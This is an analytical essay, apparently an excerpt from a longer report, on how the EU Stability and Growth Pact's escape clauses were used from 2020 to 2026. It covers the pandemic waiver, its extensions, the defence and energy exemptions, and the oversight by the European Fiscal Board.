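EU GDP fell by 6.1% in 2020, according to a European Commission forecast reported by Agence Europe (2021). The euro area's combined deficit rose by 6.4 percentage points, from 0.7% of GDP in 2019 to 7.1% in 2020. The Commission attributes 4.1 of those points to the economic cycle, mainly lower tax revenue and higher spending on unemployment benefits. Without any new spending or tax cuts, the deficit would still have been close to 5% of GDP, and probably higher because the recession would have been deeper. To stay below 3%, governments would have had to raise taxes or cut spending while much of the economy was closed.

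After 2008, the Commission called for stimulus, then opened procedures over the deficits that its call had enlarged. Governments began to cut back in 2010, which the Jacques Delors Institute considers too early and blames for contributing to the debt crisis and a second recession. In 2020, by contrast, the EU gave all member states permission at the same time, before most of the money was spent. In their VoxEU article, the Board's members called the fiscal and monetary response "warranted" and had no doubt that it softened the economic and social damage, at least in the short term.

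It is harder to say how much of this was due to the clause. In a 2021 communication published by EU Monitor (2021), the Commission credited the clause's "swift activation", along with looser rules on state aid, but it was assessing its own decision. The European Fiscal Board (2021) also mentions the European Central Bank's bond purchases and the EU's joint recovery fund. The bank announced its purchases on 18 March 2020, two days before the Commission's communication on activating the clause. Without them, some heavily indebted governments might have been unable to afford the borrowing that the clause allowed.

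Although the Pact hardly restrained spending under the waiver, some governments' own finances still did. States with less room in their budgets increased spending by less in 2020, even when loan guarantees are included.

The broad exemption was also easier to defend in March 2020 than a year later. The Jacques Delors Institute called for a "carte blanche" for 2020, arguing that disputes between states over particular measures would waste time when nobody knew how large the shock would be. It expected those disputes to become more important once the damage was clearer. By June 2021 the Commission could tell which deficits were likely to fall below 3% by 2022, so it had a basis for treating states differently.

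### Exit terms as a separate choice

The EU could have activated the clause just as quickly and broadly while still providing for its end, for instance if the ministers had added a sentence to their statement saying when they would review the exemption. On 1 July 2020, in its *Assessment of the fiscal stance appropriate for the euro area* (2020), the European Fiscal Board judged the activation justified but pointed out that it still had no review date or exit conditions, and asked for both as soon as possible. The Board suggested a review in spring 2021, as Bion reported in *European Fiscal Board recommends review of freezing of Stability Pact* (2020).

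In a paper for the European Parliament, the economists Martin and Ragot argued that the end of the exemption should depend on the state of the economy, not on a date. One of their tests was a return to pre-crisis GDP per head, which anyone can check. Another was prior agreement on a reform of the Pact, which seems a poor condition because governments that liked the exemption could prolong it by failing to agree.

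The Commission did not set out conditions for ending the exemption until March 2021, almost a year after activation. Until then, governments had to guess when the rules would return. According to the Board's members, several national fiscal watchdogs complained that this made it harder to advise their budget authorities. Tesche points out that a government expecting the clause to end too soon might have spent too little, for fear of a deficit procedure afterwards. That concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument against an early fixed deadline than against exit terms in general.

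The European Fiscal Board (2022) found that some states raised spending further in 2021, when the need for crisis measures should have been receding, and that a sizeable part of the increase was permanent. Clear exit terms might not have stopped them, but a review date would have required the Commission and the ministers to reconsider whether the emergency still justified the exemption.

Setting a review date does not commit anyone to ending support. The European Fiscal Board asked for a review date in its July 2020 assessment, and in the same document warned governments against withdrawing support too early.

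## How the exemption was extended until the end of 2023, and how it ended

The ministers who agreed to the exemption on 23 March 2020 gave it no end date, so it would continue until somebody decided to stop it. The Commission reconsidered the exemption each spring, when it advises governments on their budgets for the following year, and kept the clause active for 2022 and 2023. The exemption ended on 31 December 2023, after 45 months and eight days.

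| Date | Step | Stated reason | Expected end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2020 | Activation | Severe downturn expected from the pandemic | None given |
| 3 March 2021, confirmed in June | Extension through 2022 | Output not expected to regain its end-2019 level until mid-2022 | End of 2022 |
| 23 May 2022 | Extension through 2023 | War, energy prices, supply disruptions and uncertainty | End of 2023 |
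| 8 March 2023 | Confirmation of the end | Economies had come through both shocks | End of 2023 |

### The test of March 2021

The European Commission's *One year since the outbreak of COVID-19* (2021) set out the first test for ending the exemption. The Commission would compare output in the EU or the euro area with its level at the end of 2019. It had considered other indicators and found problems with each. Estimates of the gap between actual and potential output were too uncertain after such an unusual shock. Growth rates would look strong in 2021 because 2020 had been so bad. Unemployment figures understated the damage because governments were paying firms to keep idle workers employed.

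Anyone can check whether a test based on the level of GDP has been met, and this one was not especially lenient. The Commission expected output to regain its end-2019 level towards the middle of 2022 but to remain below its pre-crisis trend at the end of that year, so a test based on the trend would have justified a longer exemption.

The test's weakness was that it did not bind the Commission. It was only the "key quantitative criterion" in an overall assessment of the economy, which the Commission would make itself. Paolo Gentiloni, the economy commissioner, said "We don't have a set of rules on this matter" (Agence Europe, *European Commission suggests continuing freeze of Stability and Growth Pact into 2022*, 2021). He called the criteria an initial attempt and denied that the timing was related to the coming elections in Germany and France.

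Based on the forecast available in March, the test pointed to keeping the clause through 2022 and ending it as of 2023. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission vice-president in charge of economic policy, said the finance ministers gave the guidance "broad support" (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Dombrovskis at the informal ECOFIN press conference*). In June the Commission confirmed the extension. Some outside observers wanted governments to spend more. The European Policy Centre's *Steady as she goes* (2021) welcomed the extension but doubted that governments would spend enough.

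The European Fiscal Board's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) is more critical. Looking back, the Board thought that conditions had seemed right for ending the clause in spring 2021, when forecasters expected growth of almost 4.5% in both 2021 and 2022. But output was still below its end-2019 level when the Commission decided, so the first extension was justified under the kind of test the Board itself had suggested in July 2020.

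The Commission also argued more generally that withdrawing support too early was riskier than keeping it too long, which favoured extension. Gentiloni said it was "better to err towards doing too much rather than too little". This was a reasonable view in early 2021, when interest rates were very low and the cuts of 2010 were a recent memory. But it depended on extra borrowing doing little harm, which was less clear a year later.

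### The extension of May 2022

The economy recovered faster than the Commission had forecast. EU output was back at its pre-crisis level in the third quarter of 2021, according to the European Commission's *Fiscal policy guidance for 2023* (2022). The Commission published that guidance on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and still expected the clause to end as of 2023. Because its forecast did not account for the invasion, it promised to reassess the clause's end date in the spring.

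On 23 May 2022 the European Commission proposed keeping the clause active for another year. Its *2022 European Semester* (2022) cited the war, unprecedented increases in energy prices, continuing supply problems and the risk that growth would disappoint. The Commission restated the 2021 criterion but also argued that governments should be able to respond to the economic effects of the war, a consideration that had not been part of the test. It concluded that the EU was "not yet out of a period of severe economic downturn" and invited the Council to endorse that conclusion.

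The Commission acknowledged in the same document that output had met the 2021 test about eight months earlier, and it forecast that EU GDP would grow by 2.7% in 2022 and 2.3% in 2023. It had also relied on a forecast in March 2020, when it expected a collapse. In 2022 it extended the clause in case its growth forecast was wrong, although the regulations refer to periods of severe downturn and not to the risk of one.

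The European Fiscal Board (2022) objected within a month. Its chair, Niels Thygesen, said not all member states were convinced but the Council would probably go along. In October he said, in remarks published with the Board's annual report, that the EU had extended the clause "without a sufficient economic case being made".

Gentiloni defended the extension by saying that the clause now served a different purpose. In 2020 the EU had supported budgets "in all directions", he said, whereas it was now moving towards more targeted and limited help. Bion (2022) also reported finance ministers' reactions in *Continued freezing of Stability Pact does not change fiscal stance at euro area level*. Bruno Le Maire of France called the extension "wise and useful" because it left room to protect people from high living costs. Christian Lindner of Germany said that fighting inflation required governments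 to reduce deficits and debt, and that Germany would apply its own debt brake again from 2023.

Nobody knew in May 2022 how much gas Europe would have that winter, and governments had to draft their 2023 budgets by October. But the EU had needed only ten days to activate the clause in 2020, and it could have activated it again if the economy had collapsed. The Pact also still had its narrower exception for unusual events, which could cover costs such as housing refugees.

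The kind of shock also matters, because scarce and expensive imported energy makes a whole country poorer, and a general increase in public spending can't replace the missing gas. Extra spending mostly adds to inflation, which the Commission expected to reach 6.8% that year. The Commission accepted this argument and advised against a broad increase in spending in 2023, but it kept a clause designed to allow large deficits everywhere. A government that ignored the advice faced no obvious penalty, and Thygesen warned in June that compliance might not improve.

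Martin and Ragot (2021) proposed tying the exit to conditions instead of a date. The Commission adopted roughly that principle in March 2021, then set it aside once the economy had met the condition. Such a condition needs somebody who is obliged to act on it.

Martin and Ragot also wanted the principle to apply to each country separately. This might have made little difference by 2023, because the Commission's winter forecast was for output to exceed pre-pandemic levels in every member state by the end of 2022. They also proposed keeping the exemption until the Pact was reformed, which would have prolonged it into 2024.

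### What governments spent

The permanent spending increases of 2021 came before the energy crisis. EU GDP grew by more than 5% that year and the combined deficit fell by about two percentage points, but the European Fiscal Board found that the recovery alone should have reduced the deficit further. The Board also found that budget balances worsened when interest payments and the effect of the economic cycle were excluded.

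Energy support followed, and in May 2022 the Commission estimated that the measures governments had adopted since the previous autumn would cost 0.6% of EU GDP that year. It warned that the cost would rise if governments prolonged or widened them. They did, and the measures cost €200 billion in 2022, or 1.2% of GDP, according to the Board. The IMF's *The 2026 Energy Shock* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 2.5% of GDP, but that figure is for household support over 2022 and 2023.

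Most of the energy support was given regardless of need. The Commission had asked for temporary help aimed at vulnerable households and exposed industries, but the Board found that only a quarter of it was targeted. By the IMF's count, roughly 70% of the cost came from measures that were untargeted, distorted prices, or both. A cap on energy prices or a cut in fuel tax helps everyone who buys energy, and richer households buy more of it. Fully compensating the poorest 40% of households would have cost 0.9% of GDP, about a third of what governments spent.

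The EU's combined deficit nevertheless fell by more than one percentage point in 2022, to 3.4% of GDP, and debt fell by around four points, the largest drop on record. Much of this improvement was due to inflation, which raised tax revenue and nominal GDP before it had fully fed through to spending. The Board therefore looked at the growth of net expenditure, which leaves out such windfalls. In states with debts above 60% of GDP, spending grew considerably faster than the economy could sustain in the medium term, even excluding the pandemic and energy measures. States with lower debts stayed within that limit.

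Some of the support also lasted much longer than the price shock. Euro-area inflation peaked at 10.6% in October 2022. In March 2023 the Commission asked governments to phase out their energy measures, starting with the least targeted. Three years later, Alfred Kammer, head of the IMF's European department, said some countries still had "temporary" measures from that crisis, according to the Irish Examiner's *IMF warns EU not to shield consumers and businesses from energy price spike*.

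### How much of this the clause explains

Governments outside the EU were not bound by the Pact, and in 2020 several of them spent more than EU states did. According to the Commission, new budget measures that year came to close to 17% of GDP in the United States, more than 16% in the United Kingdom and about 15.5% in Japan, compared with close to 4% in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the automatic effects of the recession on taxes and benefits added about another 4% of GDP in the EU. Still, it is hard to argue that the clause made governments want to spend, since EU governments had also broken the deficit limit in 2009, when they had no such clause.

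Differences between EU states support the same conclusion. Every state had the same exemption, but those with high debts used it for lasting spending increases, while those with low debts generally did not. The Board notes that it had seen this pattern before and that states with weak public finances had often broken the rules. The fair comparison for 2022 is therefore with how governments usually applied the Pact, which was already fairly loosely.

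Governments paid for the first year of energy support under the 2021 extension, which the Commission had justified by the pandemic. The May 2022 decision applied to 2023 budgets, so it can't explain most of what governments spent in 2022, although governments did learn from it that the normal limits would not return in January 2023. Any "temporary" measures that survived until 2026 outlasted the clause by more than two years, so their survival needs another explanation, probably that voters notice when a subsidy ends.

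The clause made poor targeting easier. If governments had paid out only the targeted quarter of their energy support in 2022, and nothing else had changed, the EU's combined deficit would have been about 2.5% of GDP instead of 3.4%. On average, they could have protected vulnerable households and stayed below the 3% limit. With the rules in force, a finance minister could have cited the limit to argue against a general price cap. The exemption weakened that argument, and only the Commission's advice replaced it.

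The Commission had measured spending growth against a nominal benchmark, but in its final assessment of 2022 it softened this standard by adjusting the benchmark for higher inflation. The change had no practical effect while the clause was active, but the Board criticised it for making the rules less predictable.

The clause probably had little effect on how much governments spent in 2020. It had a larger effect on spending in 2022 and 2023, because it removed a reason to choose cheaper and better-targeted measures after the recession ended. The size of that effect is uncertain because no EU government was subject to the normal rules in those years.

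### The end of the clause

In May 2022, when the European Commission proposed the second extension, it also said the conditions for ending the clause as of 2024 were met. This time it kept to the date, which it confirmed on 8 March 2023 in its *Fiscal policy guidance for 2024* (2023). The confirmation came almost ten months ahead, so governments could prepare their 2024 budgets knowing the exemption would be over. Gentiloni said that activating the clause had been "the right thing to do" and that it had let governments cushion both the pandemic and the war.

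But the Commission did not plan to go straight back to the old rules. It thought applying them alone would no longer be appropriate after the pandemic, and a reform was under negotiation. In the meantime, it would give each state a numerical limit on spending growth, using ideas from the reform that were compatible with existing law. It also postponed any new excessive deficit procedure until spring 2024, when it would have the deficit figures for 2023.

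Spring 2023 was the fourth in a row in which the Commission opened no new procedure over the deficits of the pandemic and energy crisis. In May 2022 it had reported on 18 states with possible breaches, again cited exceptional uncertainty, and promised to reconsider in the autumn, but no procedures followed. Its May 2023 report is the source of a widely quoted count of 16 states out of 27 in breach. That count is not simply the number of states that ran deficits above 3% in 2022, because the European Commission (2023) also considered planned deficits for 2023 and compliance with the debt limit.

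The clause ended as planned on 31 December 2023. If it had ended when the Commission predicted in 2021, the exemption would have lasted 33 months instead of 45. Ending it after 18 months, when output had recovered, was never realistic. Governments had already drafted their 2022 budgets when the figures for the third quarter of 2021 came out, so ending the clause at once would have changed the rules in the middle of the budget process. The end of 2022 was the earliest date that met the test and fit the budget calendar.

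### The procedures of 2024

In April 2024, a week before the reformed Pact took effect, new figures showed that 11 states had run deficits above 3% of GDP in 2023. The deficits ranged from 3.4% in Estonia to 7.4% in Italy, with France at 5.5%, according to Agence Europe's *Eleven EU Member States potentially facing excessive deficit procedures*. Romania was already in the excessive deficit procedure. The European Commission's *Report prepared in accordance with Article 126(3) of the Treaty* examined the other ten, as well as Slovenia and Finland.

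In July 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven states: Belgium, France, Hungary, Italy, Malta, Poland and Slovakia. Each had a 2023 deficit of at least 4.4% of GDP. Spain, Czechia and Estonia, which had exceeded the limit by less than one percentage point, avoided a procedure.

The wait had been long for Belgium, whose deficit had been above 3% of GDP every year since 2020, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)598* (2024). The deficit fell from 5.4% in 2021 to 3.6% in 2022, but rose to 4.4% in 2023, the last year of the exemption. A procedure opened in 2021 or 2022 with a long deadline might have given the government a reason to keep reducing the deficit.

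For much of 2024 the old rules applied in law, but the Commission and the governments were preparing for the new ones. In October 2025 the European Fiscal Board gave this transition a mixed review. It said the Commission had relaxed its supervision during that period, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase to revised Stability Pact*. Pieter Hasekamp, who had succeeded Thygesen as the Board's chair, said the new rules "could have got off to a better start".

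The Commission ended the exemption on the announced date and then proposed procedures against large states such as France and Italy, which is evidence against the view that the exemption had become permanent. The record is less favourable on the first part of the definition of "routine", because the EU extended the exemption for a new reason after the original one had faded. Governments also returned to a different Pact from the one they had left. The Board had supported the general direction of the reform, but in 2023 it suggested that legislators consider dropping the option of three extra years for adjustment.

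## New exemptions for defence in 2025 and energy in 2026

Less than eleven months after the reformed Pact took effect, the Commission invited every member state to apply for an exemption from it so that governments could spend more on defence. In June 2026 the Commission offered to widen that exemption to energy investment. Both steps relied on the national escape clause rather than the general one. The 2024 reform had rewritten the national clause with the pandemic years in mind.

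### The two clauses after the reform

Some governments, notably Germany's, feared that the Commission had applied the general clause too permissively. *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure* (Pench, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, traces the stricter procedure of 2024 to this concern. Regulation (EU) 2024/1263, the main text of the reform, fills several of the gaps left in March 2020. Under Article 25, the Council must adopt a formal recommendation to activate the general clause, normally within four weeks of receiving one from the Commission. A statement by finance ministers is no longer enough. The Council can extend the one-year exemption more than once, by up to a year each time, if the severe downturn "persists". The European Fiscal Board must give an opinion on each extension.

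This wording would have made the May 2022 extension harder to justify, because output had already recovered. But it might not have prevented the extension, since Article 25 doesn't define how deep a downturn must be or when it ends.

The national clause, in Article 26, requires exceptional circumstances and a major impact on public finances. The regulation's preamble gives "unpredictable exogenous events" as an example of such circumstances and adds that they should require counter-cyclical measures, meaning spending or tax cuts that support a weak economy. As with the general clause, each extension can last up to a year, and only if the circumstances persist. But the first term has no maximum length. The Council only has to set "a time limit", and the Board doesn't have to give an opinion at any stage.

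Neither exemption may endanger medium-term sustainability. This condition dates from 2011, and Pench points out that nobody has ever turned it into a working test. The reform at least requires the Commission to produce an analysis showing that a state meets the condition, and to make that analysis available to the European Parliament.

Another new provision, which has attracted less attention, affects the control account that the Commission keeps for each state. The account is a running tally of how far the state's spending has strayed from the path the Council set. A large enough balance can lead to an excessive deficit procedure against a state with high debt. Under Article 22, the account "shall not record deviations" while an escape clause applies to that state. The regulation doesn't specify what happens afterwards, for example whether a government has to make up for the extra spending.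 Pench suggests that the drafters assumed emergency spending would end with the emergency.

### How the defence exemption works

EU leaders endorsed coordinated use of the national clause on 6 March 2025, and the Commission published the terms on 19 March. A state could exceed its spending path by up to the increase in its defence spending since a reference year, normally 2021, measured as a share of GDP. The excess could not be more than 1.5% of GDP in any year. The exemption would run from 2025 to 2028.

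In the earlier example of a country with a GDP of €500 billion, if defence spending rose from 1.4% to 2.2% of GDP, the country could exceed its path by 0.8% of GDP, or €4 billion. If defence spending rose by 2% of GDP, or €10 billion, only €7.5 billion would be exempt. The other €2.5 billion would count as ordinary overspending, as would any extra spending on pensions or roads.

The clause is meant for individual states, and investors might take an application as a sign that a government is in trouble. According to Pench, the Commission seems to have invited all states to apply together in order to reduce this stigma. The invitation also drew in governments that hardly needed the exemption, since the reformed Pact leaves states with low debts largely free to borrow as long as their deficits stay below 3% of GDP.

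The Commission backed the first 15 requests on 4 June 2025, and the Council approved them on 8 July. The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendations allowing Member States to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2025) lists the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), Denmark, Finland, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Bulgaria, Greece, Portugal and Belgium. Germany followed in October. Spain became the eighteenth state in June 2026.

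Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the exemption could allow about €650 billion of extra spending over four years. Pench notes that this is less than 1.5% of EU GDP a year, presumably because defence budgets would grow only gradually. The exemption permits extra spending but does not fund it, so a heavily indebted government still has to borrow the money. Raising defence spending also seldom wins many votes.

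### Whether rearmament is an emergency

Pench argues that the national clause was designed for a temporary shock such as a natural disaster. By 2025, the threat from Russia had been growing for years and was likely to last. Economists usually recommend borrowing for temporary costs and paying for permanent ones with higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. On this view, an escape clause is poorly suited to a lasting rise in defence spending, and a four-year exemption is probably longer than the drafters intended. The preamble's reference to counter-cyclical measures is another difficulty, because governments were buying weapons to deter an attack, whatever the state of their economies.

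Supporters can reply that the need was urgent even if it wasn't new. The United States was turning away from Europe in early 2025, so Europeans had to do more for their own defence, and sooner. A country that arms too late may be unable to correct the mistake. The Commission said it aimed to ease the "transition to higher levels of defence spending". A government can sign contracts for air defence within months, but it may need years to raise taxes or cut other programmes by the same amount. A one-year exemption would also have been little use to a defence ministry ordering equipment for delivery in 2028.

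This is a good argument for an exemption of several years, but not for treating the spending as temporary. Defence budgets will still be high in 2029, when governments will have to fit them under the normal limits.

Pench ultimately prefers the stretched clause to the main alternative, a carve-out. Germany adopted a carve-out in March 2025, when it changed its constitution so that defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards its national borrowing limit. The exemption under the stretched clause expires in 2028, so governments will at least have to discuss the matter again.

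Spain's case shows how loosely the Council applied the legal test. In its *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026), the Council of the EU found a "major impact" on public finances, citing Spain's commitment to spend enough in future years to meet its NATO targets. Spanish defence spending was 0.9% of GDP in both 2021 and 2024 and 1.0% in 2025, and an increase of 0.1% of GDP is not obviously a major impact. The Council also let the exemption start in 2025, a year that had ended before Spain applied in April 2026.

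The Council of the EU did more to check that public finances would stay sustainable than it had in 2020. The Commission projected that if Spain used the whole exemption, its deficit in 2028 would be higher than on the agreed path by 1.1% of GDP, and its debt by 1.5% of GDP. Both increases are modest. The Council acknowledged that Spain would probably need further adjustment after 2028, and concluded that its finances would remain sustainable partly because Spain had promised to make that adjustment. Meeting the sustainability condition therefore depends partly on a promise about a later budget, which a different government may draw up.

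After the exemption ends in 2028, Spain may still exceed its path to pay for military equipment that it ordered before the end of that year, within the same 1.5% limit. This is sensible because governments often pay for equipment on delivery. But the text sets no final date for deliveries, and a government can prolong its exemption by signing contracts late in 2028.

### Whether the cap holds

The 1.5% cap was the clearest improvement on the general waiver of 2020, but Pench doubted that it had a proper legal basis. The regulation does not mention a cap, and Article 22 freezes the control account without conditions, so the Commission might have no running total to enforce one against. A single figure also could not measure a risk that differs between countries. Pench expected the Commission to announce the cap with conviction and then be "reluctant, if not unable," to apply it.

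The Council's decisions limit which deviations stay out of the control account. Spain's excludes only those "allowed by this Recommendation", so anything above the cap should be recorded in the account. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the two texts, but Article 22 has no such qualification, and a government facing a procedure over the excess could argue that the account should have stayed frozen.

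The restriction to defence has had some effect. In November 2025 the European Commission assessed euro-area budgets for 2026 and, allowing for the defence exemption, found Finland's spending plans compliant. But Finland had a deficit of 4.5% of GDP, and according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Report cards*, the Commission announced that it would propose an excessive deficit procedure because the excess over 3% "cannot be entirely explained by increased defence spending". Finland was in the procedure by June 2026. Germany, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia also had the defence exemption and ran deficits above 3% in 2025, but the Commission saw no grounds for acting against them.

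This is better enforcement than Pench predicted, though it concerned what the money was spent on, not the size of the exemption. The cap first came under pressure in June 2026, when Estonia and Latvia had used their full 1.5% and the Commission wanted to offer every participating state something more.

### From defence to energy

A war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices in early 2026. On 27 March the Commission told finance ministers that activating either escape clause was not appropriate "at this stage", according to Proto Thema (2026). It acknowledged that economic risks had grown considerably but said the general clause required a severe downturn. In May 2022 it had treated similar risks as a reason to keep the clause active.

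Less than ten weeks later, on 3 June, the Commission proposed a way to use the national clause for energy. States with the defence exemption could ask to widen it to energy spending, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. This spending could account for up to 0.3% of GDP in any year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028, within the existing 1.5% limit. For the country with a GDP of €500 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion a year and €3 billion overall.

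From February 2026, eligible measures included support for clean energy production, cleaner heating systems and electric vehicle purchases. Cuts in fuel taxes did not qualify, and an EU source doubted that gas-fired power stations would. The Commission issued guidelines in August. Its choice of measures avoided the main mistake of 2022, when most energy support went to people regardless of need. Governments could still help households with their bills, but had to fund that help within the normal limits.

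For most states the proposal did not raise the overall ceiling. A government that had used only part of its 1.5% for defence could now use some of the rest for energy. Estonia and Latvia had already used their full 1.5%, so the Commission made an exception "to preserve equal treatment", in Agence Europe's words. They could exceed the cap for energy if they showed that their finances remained sustainable. The amounts are small, and the exception is fair to two countries that spend heavily on defence. It still supports Pench's prediction, because the Commission relaxed the limit as soon as it constrained any state.

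The European Fiscal Board objected in June that widening the exemption sent "the wrong signal". The Commission answered that the safeguards remained in place. The Commission has the better argument on the amounts, since 0.6% of GDP over three years will not ruin any state's finances. But the Board's criticism concerns what governments learn from the decision. In the numerical example used earlier, this is C, the harm from encouraging later claims. Caps do little to reduce C, though they limit the direct harm H, which is small.

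The reason given for the exemption had also changed. Valdis Dombrovskis, now the economy commissioner, said the eligible measures would "strengthen the structural resilience of the European energy system". Europe had good reasons to reduce its dependence on imported fuel before the war and will have them afterwards. Higher energy prices made the investment more attractive, but it was not a response to a sudden shock. Emergency aid for households would have been, yet the Commission excluded it. Exempting the investment was probably good economic policy, because it reduces future vulnerability, but it is hard to defend as a use of Article 26.

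### The Greek and Italian requests

Kyriakos Pierrakakis, Greece's finance minister and chair of the Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers, publicly supported the Commission's proposal on 11 June (Dell'Omodarme, 2026). In August, Greece asked to use the new flexibility. The government expected it to allow more than €1 billion of additional investment by 2028, according to Skai's *Greece requests activation of escape clause amid energy security concerns*.

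Pierrakakis announced the Council's approval on 9 October 2026. Fourlis (2026) reported it under the headline *«Πράσινο φως» για μείωση της τιμής στα καύσιμα από το ECOFIN* ("Green light" from ECOFIN for lower fuel prices), although cuts in fuel tax were not eligible. An exemption can still help to pay for such cuts indirectly. If a government would have made some of the exempted investments anyway, excluding them from the calculation leaves room for the cuts under its spending limit.

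Before the first approval came through, Greece and Italy asked to widen the national clause further. Euro-area ministers discussed the request on 8 October and left it for national leaders to take up (Kostaki, 2026, *Στους ηγέτες το αίτημα για διεύρυνση της ρήτρας διαφυγής*). The Board's warning implied this kind of follow-up claim, although this one is only a request.

Italy did not yet have a defence exemption, so it applied for defence and energy together. The Council agreed on 9 November. Di Capua (2026) reported in *Ok Ue all'Italia sulla clausola di flessibilità per difesa ed energia* that Italy plans to use up to 0.3% of GDP for defence and up to 0.3% for energy in both 2027 and 2028. These amounts are the full energy allowance but only a fifth of the defence allowance. Finance Minister Giancarlo Giorgetti called the inclusion of energy "an Italian battle" that would be useful to every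 European country that wanted it.

The energy money is mainly for renewable power and storage, sustainable transport, including local services and railways, and making schools, hospitals and other public buildings more energy-efficient. Most governments would put such projects in an ordinary investment budget. Italy has to report on them every six months, and the Commission will check afterwards what it spent. That check can show whether a railway project was on the list of eligible measures, but not whether it was a response to exceptional circumstances.

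On 24 November 2026 the Commission published its assessments of budgets for 2027. It found Italy and Greece compliant, and Germany and Finland at risk of not complying. A year earlier it had found all four compliant. Germany, which had pressed hardest for strict numerical limits in the 2024 reform, has had the defence exemption since 2025, so an exemption doesn't guarantee a finding of compliance. If the Commission allowed for exempted spending as it had in 2025, Italy could be compliant while spending up to 0.6% of GDP more than its original path permitted.

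### Whether exemptions have become routine

An escape clause covers many member states in every calendar year from 2020 to 2028 except 2024. The use of these clauses is therefore routine, if "routine" simply means frequent.

But the count treats very different exemptions as equal.

| | General clause, 2020–2023 | Defence, 2025–2028 | Energy, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | All 27 | 18 by June 2026, then Italy | Greece, then Italy |
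| Request needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest excess | No limit | 1.5% of GDP | 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total, normally within the 1.5% |
| Eligible spending | Any | Defence | Listed energy measures |
| End date when granted | None | End of 2028, later for equipment already ordered | End of 2028 |

The count also depends on the starting year. The general clause went unused from 2012 to 2019, so counting from 2012 gives eight years with exemptions out of 17. This is somewhat too low because it omits the states that used the older exception for unusual events. The number of states is misleadingly high, since some governments joined the defence exemption without much need for it.

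The fuller definition of "routine" has three parts, and the newer exemptions compare differently on each. The first is whether the authorities keep extending an exemption after its original reason has faded, as they did with the general clause in 2022. The defence exemption has not yet been renewed, and the original reason for it, Russia's war against Ukraine, had not faded when the Council approved Spain's request in June 2026. However, by granting four years at once, the Council avoided the annual reviews that the reform had introduced for extensions.

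The evidence is strongest on the second part, whether the reasons become more ordinary. The EU's reasons went from a pandemic to a war, then to a long-term military build-up, and then to insulating schools. Each step had a reasonable justification and made the next one easier. The energy exemption would have been much harder to propose if 17 states had not already had a defence exemption to widen.

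The record is short and mixed on the third part, whether a new exemption regularly replaces an old one. The normal limits returned for a year, under a new Pact and with fairly relaxed supervision. The defence exemption then came from a different clause, for a different reason and with a much smaller scope. In March 2026 the Commission also refused to reactivate the general clause, although energy prices were rising as they had in 2022. Narrow exemptions have therefore become easier to obtain, while the broadest one has become harder to obtain.

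The defence exemption expires at the end of 2028, around when many states' spending plans end. The Commission has not ruled out an extension. Each government would have to request its own, the Council could grant no more than a year at a time, and the exceptional circumstances would have to persist. By then the higher defence spending will be part of ordinary budgets, and any government that has not found a permanent way to pay for it will have a strong reason to request an extension.

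## Which outside checks limited the exemptions

If governments ask for more time in 2028, the Commission will make the proposal and the finance ministers will decide. People outside those two institutions can restrain them only indirectly. The European Fiscal Board's economists have tried to do so by publishing criticism, and investors may have done so by demanding higher interest. Only judges have stopped a government from using an emergency exemption, and they did so in Germany under the national debt limit, not the Pact.

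### The Fiscal Board and its single escape clause

In October 2019, before the pandemic, the Board had already proposed replacing the Pact's many indicators with one limit on spending growth, linked to a debt target, and adding a general escape clause based on independent analysis. According to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board proposes a “radical” simplification of Stability and Growth Pact*, the Board noted that the Commission and the Council used political discretion in applying the rules, which made it hard to impose sanctions.

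After the first year of the pandemic, the European Fiscal Board criticised a tendency "to improvise new forms of flexibility" in bad times and called for a single escape clause with well-specified conditions. A single clause prevents a government that fails to qualify under one exception from trying another. Agence Europe reported that the Board wanted the law to reserve the clause for truly exceptional circumstances and to tie its activation and end to independent analysis. It also wanted the law to name the body in charge and set out how the normal rules would return.

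The effect of such a clause depends on how far the analysis binds politicians. If they only have to obtain it, they can extend an exemption without its support, as they did in May 2022, when the Board saw no sufficient economic case for an extension. A requirement for an independent finding that the downturn was continuing would have blocked that extension.

In the 2024 reform, legislators chose the weaker version. The European Fiscal Board lists its opinion on extending the general clause among the advice it provides at the request of the Commission or the Council, and neither has to follow it. This strengthened outside scrutiny of the general clause, which had just caused trouble, but legislators also kept a separate national clause. Every exemption since then has used the national clause, which needs no opinion from the Board.

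The Board commented anyway. It had accepted the defence exemption, with conditions, because it saw a clear emergency, but it found the case for energy less obvious. Its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, said that reinterpreting the rules for each new crisis "weakens credibility", according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*. The Board's acceptance of the defence exemption should have given this criticism some weight. The Council approved the energy exemptions for Greece and Italy a few months later.

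National fiscal watchdogs have had a similar experience. The Network of EU IFIs' *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026) surveyed these bodies, and most named defence spending as the main risk to public finances, particularly once the exemption expires. Watchdogs in nine of the 27 member states thought it implausible that debt would be falling by the end of the current adjustment period. The network concluded that its members kept reporting the same problems without prompting the corrective action the rules provide for.

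Advice may have influenced the law more than individual decisions. The 2024 reform met some of the Board's requests from 2021, but it can't be attributed to the Board alone because Germany's government also wanted stricter terms. The changes came too late to affect the exemption that had prompted the Board's advice.

### Germany's unused €60 billion

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has its own debt brake, which limits federal borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year, after adjustment for the economic cycle. For an economy of €4 trillion, roughly Germany's size, that is €14 billion. Parliament may exceed the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and substantially harms its finances. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, must agree and adopt a repayment plan.

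The Bundestag first declared such an emergency on 25 March 2020, because of the pandemic. It initially authorised about €180 billion of borrowing for 2021. It added €60 billion that spring, but the government turned out not to need the extra money.

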